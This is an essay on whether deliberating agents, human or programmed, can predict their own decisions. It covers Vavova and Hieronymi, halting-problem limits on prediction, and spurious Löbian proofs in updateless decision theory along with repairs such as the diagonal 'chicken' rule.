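Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek refuted an implausible version of the thesis and missed the best one. The problem arises with difficult choices, but he discusses easy ones, such as which wine to drink. Suppose you have kept only 30% of your past exercise resolutions and are wondering whether to train for a marathon. If you believe you will keep this one, you go against your evidence. If you don't believe it, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to train. But a person who never made difficult resolutions would never marry or give up smoking. Vavova thinks the problem is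 especially pressing for women deciding whether to pursue a career in philosophy, where women hold an estimated 16.6% of full-time posts.

Like Marušić, she thinks you shouldn't treat your 30% record as you would a 30% chance in the marathon's lottery, because keeping the resolution is up to you. In her version of the thesis, deliberation complicates prediction. You can have a credence about whether you will succeed, and you should use it in planning, as a smoker does by arranging support before trying to quit, but it has a different significance from the same number in a lottery.

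Vavova sketches two possible accounts of that difference. You could accept that the chance of keeping the resolution is 30% and still be more than 30% confident that you will. Or you could treat your record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Neither account seems convincing as it stands. Your earlier resolutions were up to you too, and you broke 70% of them, so the record already reflects what you do when it is up to you. Vavova identifies a real problem for anyone who tells the runner simply to believe the figures, but she hasn't shown that the figures are wrong.

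### Certain but not yet decided

Hieronymi argues that you can be certain of what you will do and still have to decide to do it. Her paper is a draft from April 2026, which she presented at the Aristotelian Society on 18 May. The Society lists it for issue 3 of volume CXXVI, and the published version may differ in detail. In a handout for the talk, *Decision and Prediction*, she sets out the claim she is attacking, which is that making a decision about a part of the future you regard as certain is impossible, irrational or at least somehow problematic.

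Her counterexamples are what she calls happy cases, in which you predict you will do what you would also choose to do. For example, you are certain you will take the job or marry your partner. Your best friend is certain too, for the same reasons, since you both know what you care about and what will convince you. It would still be unreasonable not to make the decision.

One objection is that you are certain only because you have already decided. You made up your mind while thinking about your partner, and your certainty is what Anscombe calls practical knowledge. The objector adds that if someone agrees to testify because she trusts her own resolve, then before agreeing she is certain only that she will hold firm if she agrees, not that she will agree.

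Hieronymi concedes part of this. If you predict your choice from the same facts your friend uses, you are considering facts that you would find sufficient for deciding, so you may well decide. She therefore changes the example so that your friend tells you that you will adopt the child. You trust her judgment completely and say, "Yes, I know I will." But it is a momentous decision and you haven't made it, because you don't yet see the reasons in the way your friend expects you to. Slowly you come to see them, and you decide to adopt. Hieronymi thinks you will probably trust the prediction even more as you move towards adopting the child. If the objector were right, you would instead have to suspend your belief in the prediction before you could decide.

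In a more fanciful example, you pay neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One morning it is cold, and at seven you decide to stay on the couch, though you are still confident the scientists will change your mind. At 7:30 you change your mind and go. Your confidence at seven can't have been a decision to walk, because at seven you had decided not to.

An objector could still say that in these cases you are only very confident, not certain. That would save the weak thesis but give up the strong one, because being very confident is having a credence. The examples also undermine Ginet's description of deciding. In the adoption case, you already believe you will adopt, and deciding consists in coming to act on reasons you didn't appreciate before.

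Hieronymi thinks people find the happy cases puzzling because they confuse an outcome that is certain with one that is impervious to their choices. Your eventual death is both. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever you do, that outcome is uncertain but impervious, so it makes no sense to decide whether it will happen. Your marriage is certain but not impervious, because it won't happen unless you decide to marry, and you are certain of it partly because you are certain of that decision. To make a decision, you have to regard the future as open in the sense that it depends on what you decide. You don't have to think it might go either way, just as you can settle whether two times two is four without seriously considering that it might not be.

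The same distinction counts against Levi's premise that an act is no longer an option once the agent is certain she won't do it. An agent can be certain that she won't do B and still think that she would do B if she chose to.

### Which forecasts are at risk?

Agents couldn't use norms to predict their own decisions if nobody could know a decision before making it, however far off it was. Ginet's argument applies to any decision the agent hasn't yet formed, and Rabinowicz notes that Frederic Schick extends the weak thesis to choices the agent expects to face later. Rabinowicz illustrates the consequences with a simple game. Player X can stop at once, in which case both players get 9. If he goes on, player Y can either stop, in which case both get 0, or pass the move back to X, who then chooses between 0 each and 10 each. Going on is worthwhile only if X is at least 90% confident that Y will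 pass the move back and that he himself would then choose the 10. If X can't predict his own last move, he has no basis for going on, even though he obviously prefers 10 to 0.

The version that Levi defends applies only to the choice the agent is making now, so it doesn't rule out such forecasts. While the van hirer is deciding whether to hire the van today, she can't have an unconditional credence that she will load one tomorrow, because hiring it affects whether she does. But she needs only a conditional credence, which the strong thesis allows: the p in 200p − 60 is her credence that she will load the van if she hires it.

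Predicting a choice while making it raises a different difficulty, which comes from Hieronymi's concession. To predict the choice from her norms, an agent has to weigh the same reasons she would use to decide, so she may have already decided by the time she has a prediction. In a program, the two steps can happen at different times. The heating program can work out its verdict at 5:50 and act on it at 6:00, if it can finish the calculation in time.

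## Can an agent work out its decision before it makes it?

A program can find out what it will decide by running a copy of its own decision procedure in advance. Suppose the heating program needs 20 minutes to compare the week's schedules and has all the figures at 5:30. A copy started then reaches a verdict at 5:50. But if the program had compared the schedules itself at 5:30, it would also have reached its verdict at 5:50. Simulating itself lets the program know its decision before it acts at 6:00, but no sooner than it could have by reasoning directly.

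A verdict at 5:50 is still early enough for derivability. If the figures arrive at 5:45, derivability fails. Running a copy of the procedure can't help, because the copy has the same 20 minutes of work to do and will usually be slower, since the program also has to keep track of it. If the procedure begins with an instruction to simulate itself, each copy has to run another copy first, and none of them ever starts on the schedules.

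The program needs a shortcut to know its decision sooner. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) give the example of a gas planet. Astronomers can calculate its orbit from Kepler's laws without following its molecules. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its result is to simulate it in nearly full detail. He suspects that human brains work like this. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink thinks this is conceivable in exceptional cases but implausible as a general rule.

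### A predictor for every agent

No shortcut works for every agent, and neither does any slower method. The proof comes from Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, presents it as a contest between an agent and a Universal Predictor. With a choice between left and right, the argument is:

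1. Suppose there is a program, the Universal Predictor, that takes any agent's code and always reports correctly whether the agent will go left, go right or never decide.
2. Because the Predictor is a program, someone can write an agent that contains a copy of it.
3. This agent runs the Predictor on the agent's own code.
4. If the answer is "left", the agent goes right. If the answer is anything else, it goes left.
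5. The answer is therefore always wrong, so there is no Universal Predictor.

Nesov calls looking up a prediction and doing the opposite a diagonal step, and also proposes it as a design tool for agents.

Because real agents have deadlines, Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, also considers agents that get a fixed number of steps, T, and counts silence at the deadline as a "no". With this limit, one predictor works for all of them, since it can run any agent for T steps and check the result. Lloyd asks whether a faster method could always answer within T steps. If it could, an agent could apply it to itself and give the opposite answer by the deadline, which would make the prediction wrong. Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take longer than the agent takes to decide.

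The extra computation can be small. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) mentions a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input. These results also concern the number of steps, not how long they take, so an outsider with a faster computer can still have the answer first.

Lloyd proves that any method for working out decisions that has to work for every agent must fail on some of them, though he accepts that better methods can fail less and less often. His proofs don't establish his further conclusion, that an agent can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. One of his own examples counts against it. For years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos,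 as his wife always knew he would. She presumably wasn't simulating his deliberation, since she only had to remember his earlier lunches, and he could have remembered them too.

### Telling someone what they will do

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future states, even in a world that obeys classical mechanics. He also thought that if another machine gave it such a prediction, the prediction might become wrong, because receiving it would change the predictor. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers 2009) divides his case into three arguments. Two rest on the difficulty of storing a complete description of yourself, which would have to include the act of describing. The third draws on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. Popper argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to determine if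 the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that returns an error message to every mathematical question, and that this computer could easily predict its response.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagines a scientist who can read a person's brain and writes down what it is about to do. If the description is about the person's breathing, the scientist can allow in advance for the effect of showing it to him. MacKay argues that the scientist can't do this if the description covers the part of the brain that would take it in, because the brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description produces. The person would be wrong to believe such a description, even though the scientist can rely on it as long as the person doesn't see it.

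After the talk, an audience member, Major Hume, asked about a scientist who lies. The scientist works out that a contrary man will choose prunes for breakfast if he is told he will choose porridge. The scientist tells him "porridge" and privately predicts prunes. MacKay answered that the scientist can't claim the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would also fail if the scientist revealed it.

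A statement can be true even if announcing it would make it false, as with "Nobody in this room is speaking." Likewise, the prediction about prunes is true, although the scientist can't tell the person without making it false. MacKay therefore went too far in concluding that the private prediction isn't the truth, on the grounds that anyone would be right to believe the truth. Fink objects to a different step, arguing that the scientist may be able to find a prediction that already includes the effect of telling it to the person. Whether such a prediction exists depends on how the person responds to being told, and for some people there is none.

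In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel. When he sees the probability the machine gives to an action, he does the action if the probability is below 50% and doesn't do it otherwise. The researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its answer. Giving an intermediate probability doesn't help, because Bob's rule covers every probability from 0 to 100%.

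Bob is still predictable to an outsider. Suppose the machine has to print 0 or 1, Bob always picks the other number, and the machine prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Rummens and Cuypers point out that everyone can then work out that Bob will choose 1. The machine can work this out too, but it can't print 1, because Bob would then pick 0. Anyone else could write "1" on paper and, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests, seal it in an envelope until Bob has chosen. David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows more generally that for every predicting device there is something it can't infer, even in a finite universe and even if it can compute more than any ordinary computer, but that a second device may be able to infer it.

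If an agent such as Bob is his own predictor, he learns the prediction as soon as he makes it, and he might then rebel against it. Askell notes that Bob may be unable to stop himself from forming an accurate prediction between settling on an action and carrying it out. In that case, he can't rebel against his own predictions.

Alvin Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968) shows that even someone who wants to defy a prediction may fail. In a story quoted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), Goldman finds a library book that describes his life minute by minute. At 3:03 he turns to an entry 18 minutes ahead, which says "He is reading this sentence", and closes the book so that he won't be reading it then. He then rereads an earlier passage and loses track of time. Thinking the entry was for 3:19, he turns back to check that he has proved it wrong, and reads the sentence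 at exactly 3:21. Goldman uses the story to argue that a world in which people can read accurate predictions of their own actions might look very much like ours.

The book succeeds because its reader gets the time wrong. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". Nobody could write such a book for this box. Rummens and Cuypers criticise Goldman for blaming such failures of prediction on the predictor's lack of knowledge. Ismael likewise argues that more information or computing power would not help a predictor that has to reveal its answer before the box responds.

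Most agents aren't like the box. The heating program's rule depends only on the temperature, so if someone tells the program at 5:50 that it will switch the boiler on, the room is still at 14°C and the verdict is the same. This also answers a regress in *Self-Prediction*. To be sure that it will switch the boiler on, the program has to rule out that predicting this will make it do the opposite. Once it has, it knows something new, and it has to rule out that this knowledge will make it do the opposite, and so on. But if the program complies with its rule, it can rule out all these possibilities at once, because none of its predictions changes the temperature.

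### Shortcuts from norms

Norms can also make a simulation unnecessary. Suppose a program has to choose an electricity tariff on Friday, and its norm is to pick the one with the lower annual bill. Its usual procedure is to estimate the household's use for each of the 8,760 hours in the year and add up the cost under each tariff. On Monday it sees the prices:

| | Daily charge | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
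| Tariff A | 30p | 20p |
| Tariff B | 45p | 24p |

Over a year, B costs £54.75 more than A in daily charges, plus 4p more for every unit used, so A is cheaper however much electricity the household uses. The program can therefore work out on Monday that its usual procedure would pick A, without running that procedure.

A shortcut may still exist when neither option is better in every respect. If B's unit price were 16p, B would be cheaper for any household that uses more than about 1,369 units a year. If this household has never used fewer than 3,000, and nothing suggests that this will change, the program can be fairly confident that it will pick B without knowing whether the total will be 3,500 or 5,000.

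This is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, because the method works only for choices like this one. But it conflicts with the self-administered test at the end of his paper. According to Lloyd, you are lying if you claim that you are a decider, that you reason in ways a computer could simulate, that you can model your own behaviour, and that you can predict your decisions beforehand. If the program can model itself, it could truthfully make all four claims about its choice of tariff.

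Someone might object that an action the program can foresee so easily is a reflex rather than a decision. When a doctor taps your knee, you know your leg will kick, but you don't decide to kick. Some code does work like this. If the first line of a program shuts it down whenever a smoke alarm sounds, the program can foresee the shutdown from that line alone, and it never compares shutting down with any alternative.

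The tariff program does compare its options. It would pick B if B's prices were lower, whereas a reflex makes your leg kick regardless of what you think about kicking. The program's comparison is short because all the reasons favor the same option. Predictability isn't what makes something a reflex, since people often can't tell when they are about to sneeze.

Fink would still insist, much as Ginet did, that a deliberating agent can't already know the result. But he allows that the agent could learn the result, put it out of her mind and return to deliberating later, though he admits that this sounds "a little schizophrenic". The tariff program stops deliberating on Monday because it has found a sufficient reason to pick A, which is a normal way for deliberation to end, so it doesn't need to put the result aside and deliberate again.

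Krumm and Müller offer a better way of separating decisions from reflexes. They imagine a cook who remembers his late Canadian wife one morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer that has scanned his flat and his brain predicts the omelette. They argue that the important question is whether the computer had to represent his thoughts about his wife, not whether it finished before breakfast. If it got the answer by completely unrelated means, he might reasonably worry that those thoughts weren't the source of his choice. They conjecture that predicting most processes requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation, but they haven't settled this. The tariff shortcut isn't a simulation of that kind, because it leaves out nearly all the steps of the usual procedure, but it does use the prices, which are the program's reason for picking A.

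### Knowing that a choice will be best

For many choices, an agent has no faster way to learn what it will decide than to make the decision. Suppose a program has to compute a value for each of a million options and then take the one with the largest value. Before it starts, it knows from its code that it will take the option with the largest value, but it doesn't know which option that is. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, its credence that it will take any given one should be one in a million.

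If the program has time to finish its search, compliance and stability are enough for it to know that it will choose an option that is best by its present norms. To know which option, it also needs uniqueness and derivability. If it has time to search only 100,000 of the million values, it can know only that it will choose the best of those, which has a one in ten chance of being the best of the whole million.

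The program may know almost exactly how good its choice will be. Suppose the values are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all million fall below 0.99999 is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 0.00005. So the program can be more than 99.99% confident that its choice will be worth at least 0.99999. For any given option, it can be even more confident that it won't choose that one.

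As the program works, it gradually learns which option it will choose. If the options come in random order, the best one so far has a 50% chance of being the final choice when the program has computed half the values, and a 99% chance when 10,000 remain. But the program can't be certain until it has computed the last value, when it can make the choice anyway.

Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes the same contrast, quoting a description of intelligence as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". It also connects the contrast with Vinge's principle, that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. But the program with a million options has the same difficulty predicting its own choice, so the difficulty doesn't require a difference in intelligence.

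How much this matters depends on what the agent is planning. Suppose the program could take a default option worth 0.5 straight away, or give up 0.1 to run the search, which should leave it with about 0.9. It can decide to search without knowing what it will find. Before the railway publishes its fares, the traveller whose rule is to take the cheapest train can set aside £40 if she knows that no fare will be higher, but she can't tell her sister when to meet her at the station. The van hirer needs to know that she will load the van, not just that she will do whatever is best tomorrow.

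Even Bob can know something about his choice in advance. Before the machine prints anything, he knows he will do the opposite of what it prints, although he doesn't yet know what that will be.

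## What goes wrong when a program proves its own decision in advance?

The heating program can safely prove at 5:50 that it will switch the boiler on, because its rule depends only on the temperature. Other programs choose by proving what each possible action would lead to. If such a program proves what it will do and uses that proof in choosing, it can take the worse of two options without making a logical error.

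### Choosing by proof

Slepnev, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, imagines a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. The world is a program that calls the agent program and returns a number, the utility of the result. The agent can read the code of both. If we call its action A and the utility U, the agent works as follows:

1. For each possible action a, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = a, then U = u".
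2. It takes the action with the highest u.

The program searches for proofs in a formal system that can express facts about what programs do, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers. This is one version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

Suppose the agent's action A is to take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its utility U is the amount it takes. It can prove from the code of the world that "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 10, then U = 10", so it takes the 10.

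Nesov calls these two statements together a moral argument for taking the 10. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, he uses such arguments to explain how an agent can control a program that has no inputs. We usually control something by setting an input, such as the dial on an oven. The world program has no input to set, but when the agent makes "A = 10" true by taking the 10, "U = 10" follows from what the agent has proved.

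Nesov thinks that making an agent's action an explicit input to the world can mislead the agent. In one of his versions of Newcomb's problem, the action is such an input, but the predictor decides whether to fill the closed box by running a different program that always gives the same output as the agent. An agent that considers only the explicit input will conclude that taking both boxes adds 1,000 whatever the predictor has done. If it looks for every way the payoff depends on its action, it can also prove that the closed box is empty if it takes both.

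### When the "if" is false

In these formal systems, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. For example, "if 3 is even, then 3 = 100" and "if 3 is even, then 3 = 200" are both true.

Suppose the agent will take the 5. Then "A = 10" is false, which makes both "if A = 10, then U = 0" and "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000" true. This does no harm as long as the agent can't prove which action it won't take. But if it proves that it won't take the 10, it can prove any claim about what taking the 10 would yield. If it acts on the claim that the 10 yields 0, it takes the 5, and its proof that it wouldn't take the 10 turns out to be correct. Such a proof is valid but spurious, since its conclusion about the 10 holds only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

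The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem, where output 1 means taking only the closed box and output 2 means taking both. Nesov imagines a proof search contrived to list "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000" first. The agent compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes, which makes both statements true.

A reader pointed out in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) that people have no trouble taking the 10. Demski replied that someone who knows she will take the 10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the 5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. Those beliefs do no harm, because she takes the better bill anyway. A program could have equally absurd beliefs about taking the 10, which would keep it from doing so. Demski thinks this is hard for a person to fall into, but easy for a formal reasoner that treats itself as just another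 part of the world.

### How Löb's theorem supplies the proof

It may seem unlikely that an agent would find a spurious proof before it has chosen anything. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how it can happen. Let □P mean "P has a proof in the system", and let the arrow mean "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

Let □P mean that a system can prove P. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. In a sound system, □P → P is true for every P, because everything the system proves is true, but the system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Proving □P → P would then amount to proving that the system never proves 0 = 1, that is, that it is consistent. A system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it is,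 which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply the theorem to the two bills. Their agent spends a long time searching for a proof that the 5 is the better choice. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The argument is:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
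2. The agent will find the proof and take the 5.
3. It will get 5 dollars, so "if A = 5, then U = 5" is true.
4. It won't take the 10, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is also true.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the agent and the world, so the formal system can carry them out, as Löb's theorem requires. The agent does not take the 10 dollars, although everything it has proved is true. More reasoning won't correct the mistake, because no sound argument can refute a true statement.

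Someone could also exploit an agent this way. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to construct a valid proof that makes this agent choose an action worth 5 over one worth 10. Checking proofs for errors therefore doesn't protect the agent. Its choice also depends on which valid proofs it receives, and in what order.

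### Shorter searches and other partial remedies

In step 2, the agent has to find the proof in the time available. If its search is too short, it finds nothing and takes the 10 by default. If its search is long enough, it always takes the 5, so this agent does worse with more time to search.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they have tilted the example, because their agent takes the 10 only when it finds no proof. An agent that instead looked for proofs about both bills, shortest first, would take the 10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the world program does a long calculation before paying out the 10, a genuine proof about the 10 has to deal with that calculation. A spurious proof can ignore it, and so may be shorter. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might correctly take the 5, but would do so because of a spurious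 proof.

Length is also an unreliable sign of which claims are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would pay 10. Since Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, action 1 would presumably pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves "if A = 1, then U = 0":

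1. If the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic has proved "if A = 1, then U = 10".
2. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent finds this proof and takes action 1.
3. It can therefore prove that the payoff is 10, which means that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and action 1 pays 0.

This proof is short, and it doesn't depend on first proving that the agent won't take action 1. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

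Another suggestion is that a real program is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still go through the whole argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty about hardware may also mislead the agent about its alternatives. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

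The robot could instead occasionally try each path at random, which gives it evidence if it faces similar choices many times. But in the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that some experiments, such as the robot shutting itself off, can't be undone. An action may also turn out differently when the robot takes it at random than when it takes it because it is best, for example if someone is predicting how the robot chooses.

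### The diagonal step

Nesov's repair uses the trick that defeated the Universal Predictor. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe. In his version, the agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a statement has a proof in a formal system S. The agent does the following:

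1. If S proves "A ≠ a" for some action a, it takes a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a value u for which S proves "if A = a, then U = u".
3. It takes the action with the highest u.

If S proved "A ≠ 1", rule 1 would make the agent take action 1, and S would have proved something false. So as long as S is sound, it proves no such statement, and the agent never takes an action under rule 1.

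The rule also removes the spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. S can prove "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000" from the code of the world alone. Suppose it also proved "if A = 1, then U = 42". U can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S could conclude "A ≠ 1". The agent would then take action 1 under rule 1, which would make S unsound. A sound S therefore proves only the genuine values, so the agent takes only the closed box and gets 1,000,000.

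The halting argument shows that no ordinary program can do what the oracle does, so Nesov also gives a version with a finite search. The agent searches through proofs in order of length. Let L be the length of the longer of the two genuine proofs in Newcomb's problem, and let N be the number of steps needed to search every proof up to that length. By step N, the agent has found both genuine proofs, unless it has already acted on something else. In Nesov's version, the agent first runs this search for N steps and contradicts any prediction of its action that it finds, though it will find none if S is sound.

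This stops the agent from proving its action too early, but it could still find a spurious value within N steps. Nesov rules that out by extending the check to a larger number of steps, M. Suppose L is 500 lines, and the agent finds a proof of "if A = 1, then U = 0" that is also no longer than 500 lines. Combining it with the genuine proof that action 1 pays 1,000,000 gives a proof of "A ≠ 1" in about 1,000 lines, plus a few to derive the contradiction. Nesov chooses M large enough to cover proofs of that length. The check would then find the proof of "A ≠ 1", and the agent would take action 1, making a statement that S proves false. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent finds only the genuine values and takes the closed box alone.

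A commenter called endoself objected that N is part of the agent's code, so changing it could change the length of proofs about the agent. Raising N might then raise L, which would require an even larger N. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but said it doesn't in his example, because the two genuine proofs use only the world program and don't require analysing the agent's code. In other cases, he said, we need a value of L that is still large enough after we have used it to set M. The objection matters most for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a different program, because the agent may have to analyse its own code to prove that the two programs match.

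*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that one class of agents needs something like this rule. These agents have an oracle and test possible values for each action in a fixed order that they know, keeping the first value they can prove. Suppose such an agent first tests whether taking the 5 yields 5 and whether taking the 10 yields 0. If the system proved that the agent won't take the 10, the agent would record 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10, so it wouldn't take the 10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the agent won't take the 10, and the agent takes the 5.

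If the agent starts by testing an infinitely high value for every action, any action that the system has ruled out will look infinitely good. The agent would then take one of those actions, but a sound system cannot rule out an action that the agent takes. Starting with an infinite value therefore has the same effect as the diagonal step, without a separate rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind are guaranteed to take the best action only if the first value they test for each action is at least as high as the value of any possible outcome.

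### What the agent gives up

An agent with a diagonal step can still have conditional knowledge, such as that taking the 10 would yield 10 and taking the 5 would yield 5. But it doesn't know unconditionally that it will take the 10 until it acts. Rabinowicz's weak thesis, that an agent who is choosing isn't certain of any of her options, is therefore true of this agent, but only because the designer added a rule to make it true. The agents that act on spurious proofs show that a program can prove, while it is still choosing, what it will do, and that this can lead it to choose badly.

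Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of your possible actions. This is useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent can cooperate if it proves that its opponent will make the same choice it does, even if it doesn't know beforehand what that choice will be.

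Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. The repair is also hard to extend to agents that use credences. Such an agent works out the value of taking the 10 by assuming that it takes it, and the standard formula for this divides by its credence that it will. If that credence is 0, the formula is undefined. The obvious counterpart of the diagonal step is to immediately take any action with a credence of 0, but in the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this may make the credence only infinitesimal.

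In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether the agent has to reason about an impossibility. He is discussing a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent supposes that its own decision procedure gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the action it is considering. Such agents could exist, so this supposition isn't contradictory.

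This would work for the two bills, because any program that takes the 10 gets 10 dollars. Benson-Tilsen notes that when payoffs depend only on the action, an agent can evaluate its options by considering other possible programs. But one reason to study agents that reason about themselves is that they can recognise their own copies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to suppose that the program in the predictor is different too, which requires finding every place in the world's code where its choice matters. Slepnev says that nobody knows how to do this in general.

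### A strong agent and a weak predictor

The diagonal step doesn't help when the problem comes from knowing someone else's decision. In 2011, Slepnev posed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the closed box contains 1,000,000. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking only the closed box. But even a weak predictor can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only 1,000. The agent might have done better without the ability to simulate the predictor.

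Nesov proposes that the agent prevent itself from predicting the predictor's decision. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and if it fails, it predicts that the agent will take both. The agent searches for M steps for a proof that the predictor will predict one box. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes both boxes, which would make the prediction wrong. If the predictor's reasoning is sound, the agent can't find this proof within M steps. Nesov hopes that this leaves the agent simple enough for the predictor to prove that it takes one box.

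Wei Dai objected that simulating the predictor amounts to proving what the predictor will predict, and that a strong agent will find that proof. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent decides before it finds the proof. It uses only the conditional knowledge that the predictor will predict one box if the agent takes one. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that he wasn't offering a complete method, and that it might be good to treat all sorts of facts this way. He listed proving that the two programs arrive at one box as an open problem.

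The agent may also have reason to doubt the predictor. A note in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that in two formal versions of the problem, the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. Perhaps the agent is right, then, to take both boxes. But its system also proves that taking one box would pay 0 and fails to prove that it would pay 1,000,000, which is hard to defend as a view of what would happen if the agent took one box.

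### Moving the choice into the axioms

Nesov (2012), in *Consequentialist formal systems*, tries a different approach. If the proof search can steer an agent towards any action, he suggests, the formal system might as well make the decision. He adds axioms of this form for any statement S and value u:

If (□S → U = u) and U ≤ u, then S.

Under the new axiom, S is true if a proof of S would bring about the best possible outcome. For the choice between the two bills, the designer introduces a new symbol, B, with no meaning of its own. The agent takes the 10 if it finds a proof of B, and the 5 if it finds a proof of not-B. A proof of B would therefore lead to a utility U of 10, the highest possible. By the axiom, B is true, so the agent finds a proof of B and takes the 10.

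Nesov thinks the main technical difference is that moral arguments now start with "if 'A = 10' has a proof" instead of "if A = 10". An ordinary system that proves "A = 5" can conclude that "A = 10" is false, and then prove any claim about what would happen if it took the 10. It can't so easily conclude that "A = 10" has no proof, because that would mean proving its own consistency. One commenter thought such an agent could prove its own action without difficulty, and that the approach should work well against a weak predictor.

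The axioms turned out to be inconsistent. A commenter called Stuart applied one of them to the statement "0 = 1", with u as the highest possible utility, which gives "if (□(0 = 1) → U = u), then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the part in brackets must be false too. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the system proves that 0 = 1 has a proof and that the best outcome won't happen. If U has only finitely many possible values, the system can go on to prove every statement. Nesov accepted the objection and added it to his post, but did not fix the axioms. Even without this flaw, the axioms would apply only when the system can prove that an outcome is the best possible.

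### Could an outside observer prove it?

An observer can prove that Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but the proof assumes that S is sound. The proof can't be completed within S, because S would have to prove its own soundness, and therefore its own consistency. Set theory, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so an observer who uses set theory can predict an agent that uses Peano arithmetic.

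Rule 1 applies only to what S proves, not to what the observer's system proves, so the observer's system can prove that the agent takes one box without making the agent take both. A reader objected that this must be a mistake, because a system that proves the agent takes one box also proves that the agent doesn't take both, and by rule 1 the agent should then take both. If the agent itself used set theory, the observer would need to assume that set theory is sound as well.

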